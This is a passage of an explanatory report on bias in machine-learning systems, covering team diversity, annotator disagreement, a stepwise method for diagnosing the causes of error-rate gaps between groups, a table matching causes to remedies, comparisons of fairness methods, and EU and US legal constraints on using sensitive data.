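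The researchers then compared the 13 pairs that included at least one LGBTQ student with the 14 pairs that didn't. The LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected more of the risky features (5.2 out of 8, compared with 4.3), but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones (1.7, compared with 2.2). Overall, the LGBTQ-diverse pairs made 6.9 fair choices out of 16, compared with 6.5 for the other pairs.

That lead amounts to five or six choices across all 13 pairs, which is far too few to support the paper's title. The researchers considered the sample too small for significance tests. They also decided to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after seeing which characteristics divided the students into groups of similar size.

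de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, interviewed 25 people on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees said that diverse colleagues helped them spot bias, feel empathy for users and include more people in decisions. These accounts make the claim more plausible, since the interviewees had seen their teams at work. But people who value diversity may also be inclined to credit it, and the researchers didn't measure whether the products treated groups more equally.

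### Who decides what is offensive?

The evidence that people's backgrounds matter is stronger for annotators than for engineers. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked people with varied identities and political views to rate how toxic online posts were. More conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A filter trained on their ratings would let through more abuse of Black people and remove more of their harmless posts.

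Majority voting can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose 100 annotators judge a post, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, and 20% of group A and 90% of group B find it offensive. That is 14 + 27 = 41 votes for "offensive", so the post is labeled harmless in the training data. Ten thousand annotators in the same proportions would produce the same label, because a larger sample usually doesn't correct measurement bias.

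A panel with 50 people from each group would cast 10 + 45 = 55 votes for "offensive", so the label would change. Balancing the panel changes which group's view becomes the label, but the label still doesn't show that the groups disagree.

The alternative is to keep the individual ratings. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a text, and then how members of the group targeted by the text would rate it. The model predicted individual ratings 22% better than their baseline. A website could use such a model to remove posts that the targeted group finds offensive, even if most people don't. Somebody still has to decide whose view should count, but they can see the disagreement first.

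The same problem affects the ratings that developers use to train language models. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of annotators who prefer direct answers and 40% who prefer careful qualifications. A model trained on the average will learn to be direct with everyone. The paper proposes learning each user's preferences separately. This would suit people who prefer qualifications, but it could also teach an assistant to reproduce its user's prejudices.

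Language models already represent some groups' opinions poorly. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to US opinion polls with the public's answers, and found that people over 65 were among the groups the models matched badly. Those models are old now, but *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) found a similar problem in the reward models that guide post-training. These reward models matched several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to take a particular group's perspective didn't solve this.

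Recruiting different raters would probably remove only part of the bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of the values of reward models to pre-training, which happens before anyone rates an answer.

### Do data and incentives matter more?

Experimental evidence indicates that homogeneous teams do produce biased systems. However, a manager with a biased dataset and a limited budget should pay for a better dataset before expecting a new colleague to correct the predictions. The résumé scorer is another case for improving the data first. An all-female team that trained the same model on the same applications would have got much the same result, though it might have checked for bias against women sooner.

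Data and people are not entirely separate causes of bias, because people choose the data. Cowgill and colleagues assigned datasets at random, but a company's team picks its own, and a team that never thinks about women's results may pick a bad one. A team's bias could therefore cause data bias, though nobody has yet shown how often this happens. If it is common, requiring every dataset to be representative might prevent most of the harm without changing who is on the team.

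Whether companies hire fairly is a separate question. If a company rejects an engineer because she is a woman, it wrongs her even if its product would have been the same. West and colleagues partly separate the two issues in their recommendations. Eight cover pay, hiring and promotion, and four cover the systems themselves.

Arguing for fair hiring on the grounds that it leads to better products is risky, because the argument would fail if the products turned out no better. Arguing this way also tends to leave the few minority employees with the extra, unpaid job of finding everyone else's mistakes.

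### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Outside audits have the best record on real products. Commercial facial analysis products improved after the Gender Shades audit, though that doesn't prove the audit caused the improvements. The audit also drew on the experience of people the software failed, without requiring the companies to hire them.

Experiments on models support keeping annotators' disagreements. Fleisig and colleagues also found that developers could ask annotators about their online experiences in place of some demographic information, which makes the method easier to adopt. However, the method needs several ratings for each example and a way to tell real disagreement from carelessness.

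Participation means giving the people a system affects a say in its design. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a charity that passes on donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they thought donations should be shared, and the models then voted on where each donation should go. The researchers report that this improved how the algorithm distributed food and that participants found the process fairer. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small organisation whose participants broadly shared a goal, and agreement may be much harder to reach between, for example, a lender and the applicants it refuses.

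Reminders are easy to send, and in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment they made predictions more accurate, but they did little to reduce bias. The technical paper worked only for engineers who understood it, so a company might do better to build its correction into software, or have a specialist apply it, than to send everyone instructions.

Checklists have the least evidence of any effect on products. Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed one with 48 practitioners, who thought it could turn informal efforts into a regular process and support employees who raise concerns. The practitioners also worried that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking. An item that asks for the error rate in each group is harder to tick without doing the test than one such as "Have you considered fairness?", which is little more than a reminder.

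## How can a team find the source of a disparity and choose a remedy?

Measuring the error rate in each group reveals a disparity but not its cause. Seven tests can narrow the cause down:

1. Measure errors for each group, along with the uncertainty.
2. Check the test set.
3. Compare the labels with an independent measure.
4. Plot each group's error against the number of training examples.
5. Change the model and keep the data fixed.
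6. Change the threshold.
7. Observe how people use the system.

The order matters because later tests rely on earlier ones. For example, if the labels are wrong, the error rates in a plot of error against data will be wrong too. A team should run every test even after finding one flaw, because a system can have several.

### Is the gap real?

Suppose a bank's model is wrong about 10% of the 2,000 applicants tested in group A and 15% of the 200 tested in group B. A 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly

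gap ± 1.96 × √(p(A) × (1 − p(A)) / n(A) + p(B) × (1 − p(B)) / n(B))

where p is a group's error rate and n is the number of people tested. That gives 5 points plus or minus 5.1, so there may be no gap at all. Testing another 2,000 people from group A would hardly narrow the interval. Testing another 600 from group B would narrow it to plus or minus 2.8 points.

The measured size of a disparity can be very uncertain even when the dataset is large. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, used census records of 32,561 Americans to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They kept a fifth of the records for testing. The error rate was 8.5 points higher for men than for women, plus or minus 6.9 points.

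Comparing many groups produces false alarms. Five ethnic groups make ten pairs, and if each comparison independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Tests such as Tukey's range test correct for this.

The choice of groups matters too. Maghool and Ceravolo warn of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the totals reverses within subgroups. Suppose the bank's model makes errors on 5% of small loans and 30% of large loans for group A, and on 4% of small loans and 28% of large loans for group B. It does slightly better for group B on both. But if 90% of group A's loans are small and 90% of group B's are large, the overall error rate is 7.5% for group A and 25.6% for group B.

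The test set may be the problem, because it may underrepresent the same group as the training data or contain lower-quality recordings of one group. A team can check by running the unchanged system on a new sample of the people who will use it. If the gap changes a lot, the original test set was misleading, which is evaluation bias. Whisper, for instance, made far fewer errors on a film of Princeville speakers than on old tapes.

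### Are the labels right?

To audit labels, a team takes people with the same label and compares the groups on another measure of the same thing. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, compared the health of Black and White patients with equal risk scores. An employer could ask assessors to re-rate a random sample of old applications without seeing names or sex. If managers originally gave a set of men and women 3 out of 5, and the assessors give those men 3.0 on average and those women 3.5, the managers probably marked women down, which is measurement bias.

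A second measure used to check the first must not share its flaws. Convictions can't validate arrest records, because a conviction normally starts with an arrest. A survey of crime victims would be a better check, though only for crimes that have victims.

Labels that pass the audit can still reflect past inequality. Whether to call this historical bias is partly a moral judgement, because someone has to decide whether the system should reproduce that inequality.

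Without an independent measure, the team can still run the other tests, but they will show only how well the model predicts the recorded label.

### Would more data help?

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training set grows. Developers train the same type of model on random subsets of increasing size, several times for each size, and always test it on the same people. To find out whether one group needs more data, they change only the number of examples from that group.

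Suppose the error rate for group B is 30% with 1,000 examples, 22% with 4,000 and 18% with 16,000. The first fourfold increase cut the error by 8 points and the next by 4. If each further fourfold increase achieves half as much as the one before, the remaining cuts will be 2 points, 1 point, half a point and so on, which add up to 4. The error will therefore approach 18 − 4 = 14%. In symbols, where n is the number of examples:

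error = 14% + 16% × √(1,000 / n)

The table extends this curve and adds an invented one for group A.

| Examples from each group | Error in group A | Error in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | 30% | 16 points |
| 4,000 | 12% | 22% | 10 points |
| 16,000 | 11% | 18% | 7 points |
| 64,000 | 10.5% | 16% | 5.5 points |
| Unlimited | 10% | 14% | 4 points |

With 16,000 examples from each group, the gap is 7 points. Unlimited data of the same kind would remove 3 of them, so those 3 points are representation bias. The other 4 points have a different cause. Even a million examples would leave group B's error at about 14.5%.

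The estimated floor is very sensitive to small measurement errors. If the middle figure had been 23% instead of 22%, the floor would be 5.5%, and at 21% it would be 16.5%. With 1,000 test subjects from group B, the margin of error around 22% is about 2.6 points, so an error of one point is quite likely. Chen, Johansson and Sontag also warn that the floor is hard to estimate from a limited range of dataset sizes. The curve is more reliable for predicting the benefit of the next few thousand examples, which is usually what a team needs to know before paying for them.

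### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag split each group's error into three parts, which helps explain the remaining gap. They imagine training the same type of model many times on different random samples of the same size, then taking the models' majority vote for each person.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded features.
- Bias, here in the statistical sense, is the error that arises because the majority vote differs from the best possible prediction.
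- Variance is the error that arises because individual models depart from the majority vote, depending on which examples they were trained on.

The disparity between two groups is the sum of the three differences, ignoring the sign of the total:

disparity = |(noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B)|

Two earlier examples each show one of these parts alone. For the bank that knew only whether applicants had a steady income, the whole gap was noise, which the bank could reduce by recording another fact about them, such as their savings. For the hospital that used one cut-off for two groups, the whole gap was bias, which a more flexible model would remove. When a group's error comes from variance, the usual remedy is to collect more examples from that group.

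The differences can also cancel out. If noise is 4 points higher in group A and variance is 4 points higher in group B, the error rates are equal, but group B would still benefit from more data.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can be expected to have equal error rates only if it gets more information or performs worse than the best possible model for at least one group. They therefore recommend looking for better data before imposing a fairness constraint, especially in medicine, where deliberately making predictions worse could lead to deaths.

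Developers can estimate variance by bootstrapping, in which they draw many new training sets from the existing records, train a model on each and count how often the models disagree. Noise is much harder to estimate. In the census data, one method put it at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, while another put it at 0.1% to 4.0% for men and 0.1% to 2.7% for women. But noise doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels out when a team compares two models trained on the same features.

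The method's results differed across the three datasets. In the census data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. But the gap in false positive rates was about 8 points with the full training set, and the researchers estimated that it would stay about the same with unlimited data.

They then looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. One possible reason is that the recorded features explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay. If so, dividing "manager" into more specific jobs might help.

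The second dataset contained the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston, and the model predicted which of them would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, though they made up only 3.4% of the total and White patients made up 71%. A team that assumed the smallest group always has the highest error rate would have collected the wrong data. Error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so a team could sensibly start by collecting more records or extra features for cancer patients.

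In the third dataset, a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, and its error was larger for books by women. The researchers' estimates suggested that more reviews of women's books might remove the gap completely.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag leave biased labels out of their analysis. If managers rated women too low, the best possible model of their ratings would also score women too low, and the method would not count that as error. A team therefore has to audit the labels before plotting the learning curve.

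### The model, the threshold and the users

In the fifth test, the team trains several types of model on the same records, and several copies of each type from different random starting points. Suppose the gap is 4 points with one type and 12 with another, while copies of the same type differ by about one point. Much of the gap then comes from the choice of model and is algorithmic bias. If every reasonable model has a similar gap, the cause is more likely to be the data. The team should also compare any compressed model with the original.

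Training a separate model for each group can reduce bias but increase variance. When Chen, Johansson and Sontag tried it, errors rose in both groups because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

A team can change the threshold without retraining the model. To see whether this would help, it calculates each group's false positive and false negative rates at every possible threshold. If the gap between groups is large at the current threshold and small at another practical one, the threshold is at least partly responsible, as it was in British police searches. If the gap persists, the team should check whether the score is calibrated in each group. If it is calibrated in both groups and their base rates differ, as was roughly true of COMPAS, no single threshold is likely to equalise both error rates across the groups. If it is calibrated in only one, the problem probably lies in the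 model or its features.

Finally, the team compares the system's recommendations with people's decisions. Suppose a model recommends approving 60% of applicants in both groups. Loan officers overturn 5% of the approvals in group A and 20% in group B, and never overturn a refusal. The final approval rates are then 57% and 48%. This gap is deployment bias, and testing the model alone would not reveal it.

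Records of overrides don't show why officers made them, so someone also has to watch the officers work and ask for their reasons. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, lists three patterns to look for. People may rely on a system so much that they stop noticing its mistakes, follow it when other evidence contradicts it, or distrust it and ignore its good advice.

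These tests suit systems that make predictions about people. A chatbot often has no threshold and no single correct answer, so a team has to rely more on comparing its replies to matched prompts, such as the same question in two dialects. The team also has less software to help. Görge and colleagues note that two well-known fairness toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, mostly deal with structured data or a model's outputs, not with bias in a collection of text.

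### Which remedy fits which result?

| Type | Telltale sign | Suitable remedy | Remedy that fails | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Labels are accurate but record an unequal past | A different target, or reweighing if the groups' rates should be equal | More records from the same past | Worse predictions of past decisions |
| Measurement bias in labels | People with the same label differ by group on an independent measure | A better proxy, or new labels | More records with the same labels | Worse predictions of the old target |
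| Representation bias | A group's error keeps falling as its examples increase | More varied examples from that group | Copying a few existing examples many times | Cost, and more data collection from a small group |
| Less informative features | Groups have different error floors with every good model | New features | More examples with the same features | More intrusion into people's lives |
| Algorithmic bias | The gap changes with the model while the data stay fixed | A more flexible model, another objective or less compression | More data of the same kind | Higher running costs, or more errors in another group |
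| Evaluation bias | The gap changes with the test set | A representative test set, with results for each group | Retraining the model | The reported gap may grow |
| Deployment bias from the threshold | The gap changes with the threshold | A different threshold | More training data | Fewer errors of one kind but more of the other |
| Deployment bias from users | Decisions are more unequal than recommendations | Training, a clearer interface and checks on overrides | A more accurate model | Slower decisions |
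| Team-related bias | Nobody tested the system on the affected group | Outside audits and required tests for each group | A reminder to think about bias | Delay, and possibly bad publicity |

Outcome bias has no row because it is the disparity the team is trying to explain. The rows for labels and features can overlap because a feature, like a label, may be a poor proxy for one group. One example is a credit record that omits informal loans.

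### Do the same remedies work on different datasets?

Researchers usually group remedies by whether developers apply them before, during or after training. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), changes to the data work with any type of model but often lack strong guarantees about accuracy. Changes to training typically achieve the best balance between accuracy and fairness. Changes to the output don't require retraining.

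*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods from all three stages on 44 tasks. Three of the methods were reweighing, adversarial training and adjusting predictions to equalise error rates, and the other five were newer. The tasks combined five datasets, including COMPAS and the census income data, with four types of model and different sensitive attributes.

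Results depended heavily on the method and the task. The share of people in the disadvantaged group who got a favourable prediction rose substantially in 84.4% of tasks with the most consistent method, but in only 37.5% with the least consistent.

These gains usually came with losses for the advantaged group. The methods substantially reduced that group's share of favourable predictions in 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks. In image recognition, by contrast, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) found that fairness methods made results worse for every group, so a team can't assume that a method tested on photographs will have the same effect on loan applications.

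Chen, Li and colleagues also applied the best available method only to people in the disadvantaged group. That group's results improved, the other group's stayed the same, and overall accuracy was similar. The overall share of favourable predictions rose by only about one percentage point. This is promising, but a favourable prediction doesn't always help the person who gets it. For example, someone who can't repay a loan may be better off without it.

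In a 2018 comparison of fairness methods, Friedler and colleagues found that results varied even within a dataset, depending on how the records were split between training and test sets. Studies also tend to reuse the same few datasets. One of the five that Chen, Li and colleagues used covers only 1,000 people, and the census income data come from 1994.

Earlier work found that reducing bias for one attribute, such as sex, can increase it for another, such as race. Before adopting a remedy, a team should therefore test it on several random splits of its own data and check error rates for groups it wasn't trying to help. Methods that change the data may need extra care, because *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) reports a lack of standard tools for evaluating them.

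### Getting data on race, sex or language

A team can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, but it doesn't need this information for every customer. A test set of volunteers who report their own backgrounds may be enough to measure a disparity. Reweighing and worst-group optimisation also require group membership for the training data.

Some teams guess people's race from their names and addresses, which can distort the measured gap in error rates. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, with true error rates of 10% and 20%, and the guess is right for 80% of people in each group, whether or not the model is wrong about them. The people labelled A would have an error rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%, and those labelled B would have 18%. The measured gap would be 6 points instead of 10. If the guess is less accurate for the people the model gets wrong, the distortion could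 be larger.

European law gives special protection to data on race, health, religion and sexual orientation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to make it easier to use such data to find bias. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for this purpose. The new Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. Data on sex, age and language are not in the specially protected categories, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

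The permission applies only if the work is strictly necessary and the team shows that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. The team must limit access to the sensitive data, record its reasons for using it, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A team that changes its model later may have to collect the data again.

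The team also can't give other parties access to the sensitive data. That seems to make hiring an outside auditor harder, although auditors can collect their own test data, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

Article 4a permits tests for bias but doesn't require anyone outside the high-risk category to run them. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for harmful biases and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The amendment delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

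Lenders in the United States face a different obstacle because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids them to ask applicants about race or sex. The exceptions include mortgages and lenders' tests of their own compliance.

### Which remedies does the law restrict?

Many countries prohibit both direct and indirect discrimination. Leslie and colleagues define direct discrimination as treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, and indirect discrimination as applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A team may therefore face legal risks whether it leaves a disparity alone or corrects it by treating groups differently.

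US law is particularly restrictive about the second option and about group-specific thresholds. The selective method that Chen, Li and colleagues tested would be hard to defend in American hiring because it depends on the applicant's group.

The timing of a change can also affect whether it is legal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better than Black candidates. The Court said that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for discrimination before it discards results because of race, but that it may consider how to make a test fair before anyone takes it. By analogy, an employer is probably safer choosing a better target or a less biased model before using a hiring system than altering applicants' results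 afterwards.

Technical standards give more detailed advice but are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, describes ways to treat unwanted bias throughout a system's life. It covers classification and regression (predicting categories and numbers), so it is less useful to a team building a chatbot. Görge and colleagues criticize standards and codes of practice for lacking concrete guidance on finding and reducing bias in text data.

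### What practitioners do, and what stops them

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) looked at how projects on the code-sharing site GitHub use fairness software. It found that 44.8% applied remedies during training and 37.9% applied them to the data. The most common methods were fairness constraints and resampling, at 20.7% each. Public projects may not be typical of the systems that banks and hospitals use, and the figures don't show whether the developers had diagnosed the cause first.

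Holstein and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 company practitioners and surveyed another 267. Most of those interviewed saw data collection as the most important place to intervene, while researchers had concentrated on algorithms. This fits Chen, Johansson and Sontag's advice to look for better data first.

Andrus and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or in related jobs, and found that practitioners often couldn't get the demographic data they thought they needed to detect bias. The new European rules may remove some of the legal obstacles, but customers can still decline to state their race or religion.

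Even teams that can collect the data have trouble deciding what to measure. Madaio and colleagues (2022) worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The practitioners struggled to choose performance measures, decide which groups to compare and collect suitable test data. They often had little contact with the people their systems affected, and commercial pressure led them to put paying customers ahead of marginalised groups.
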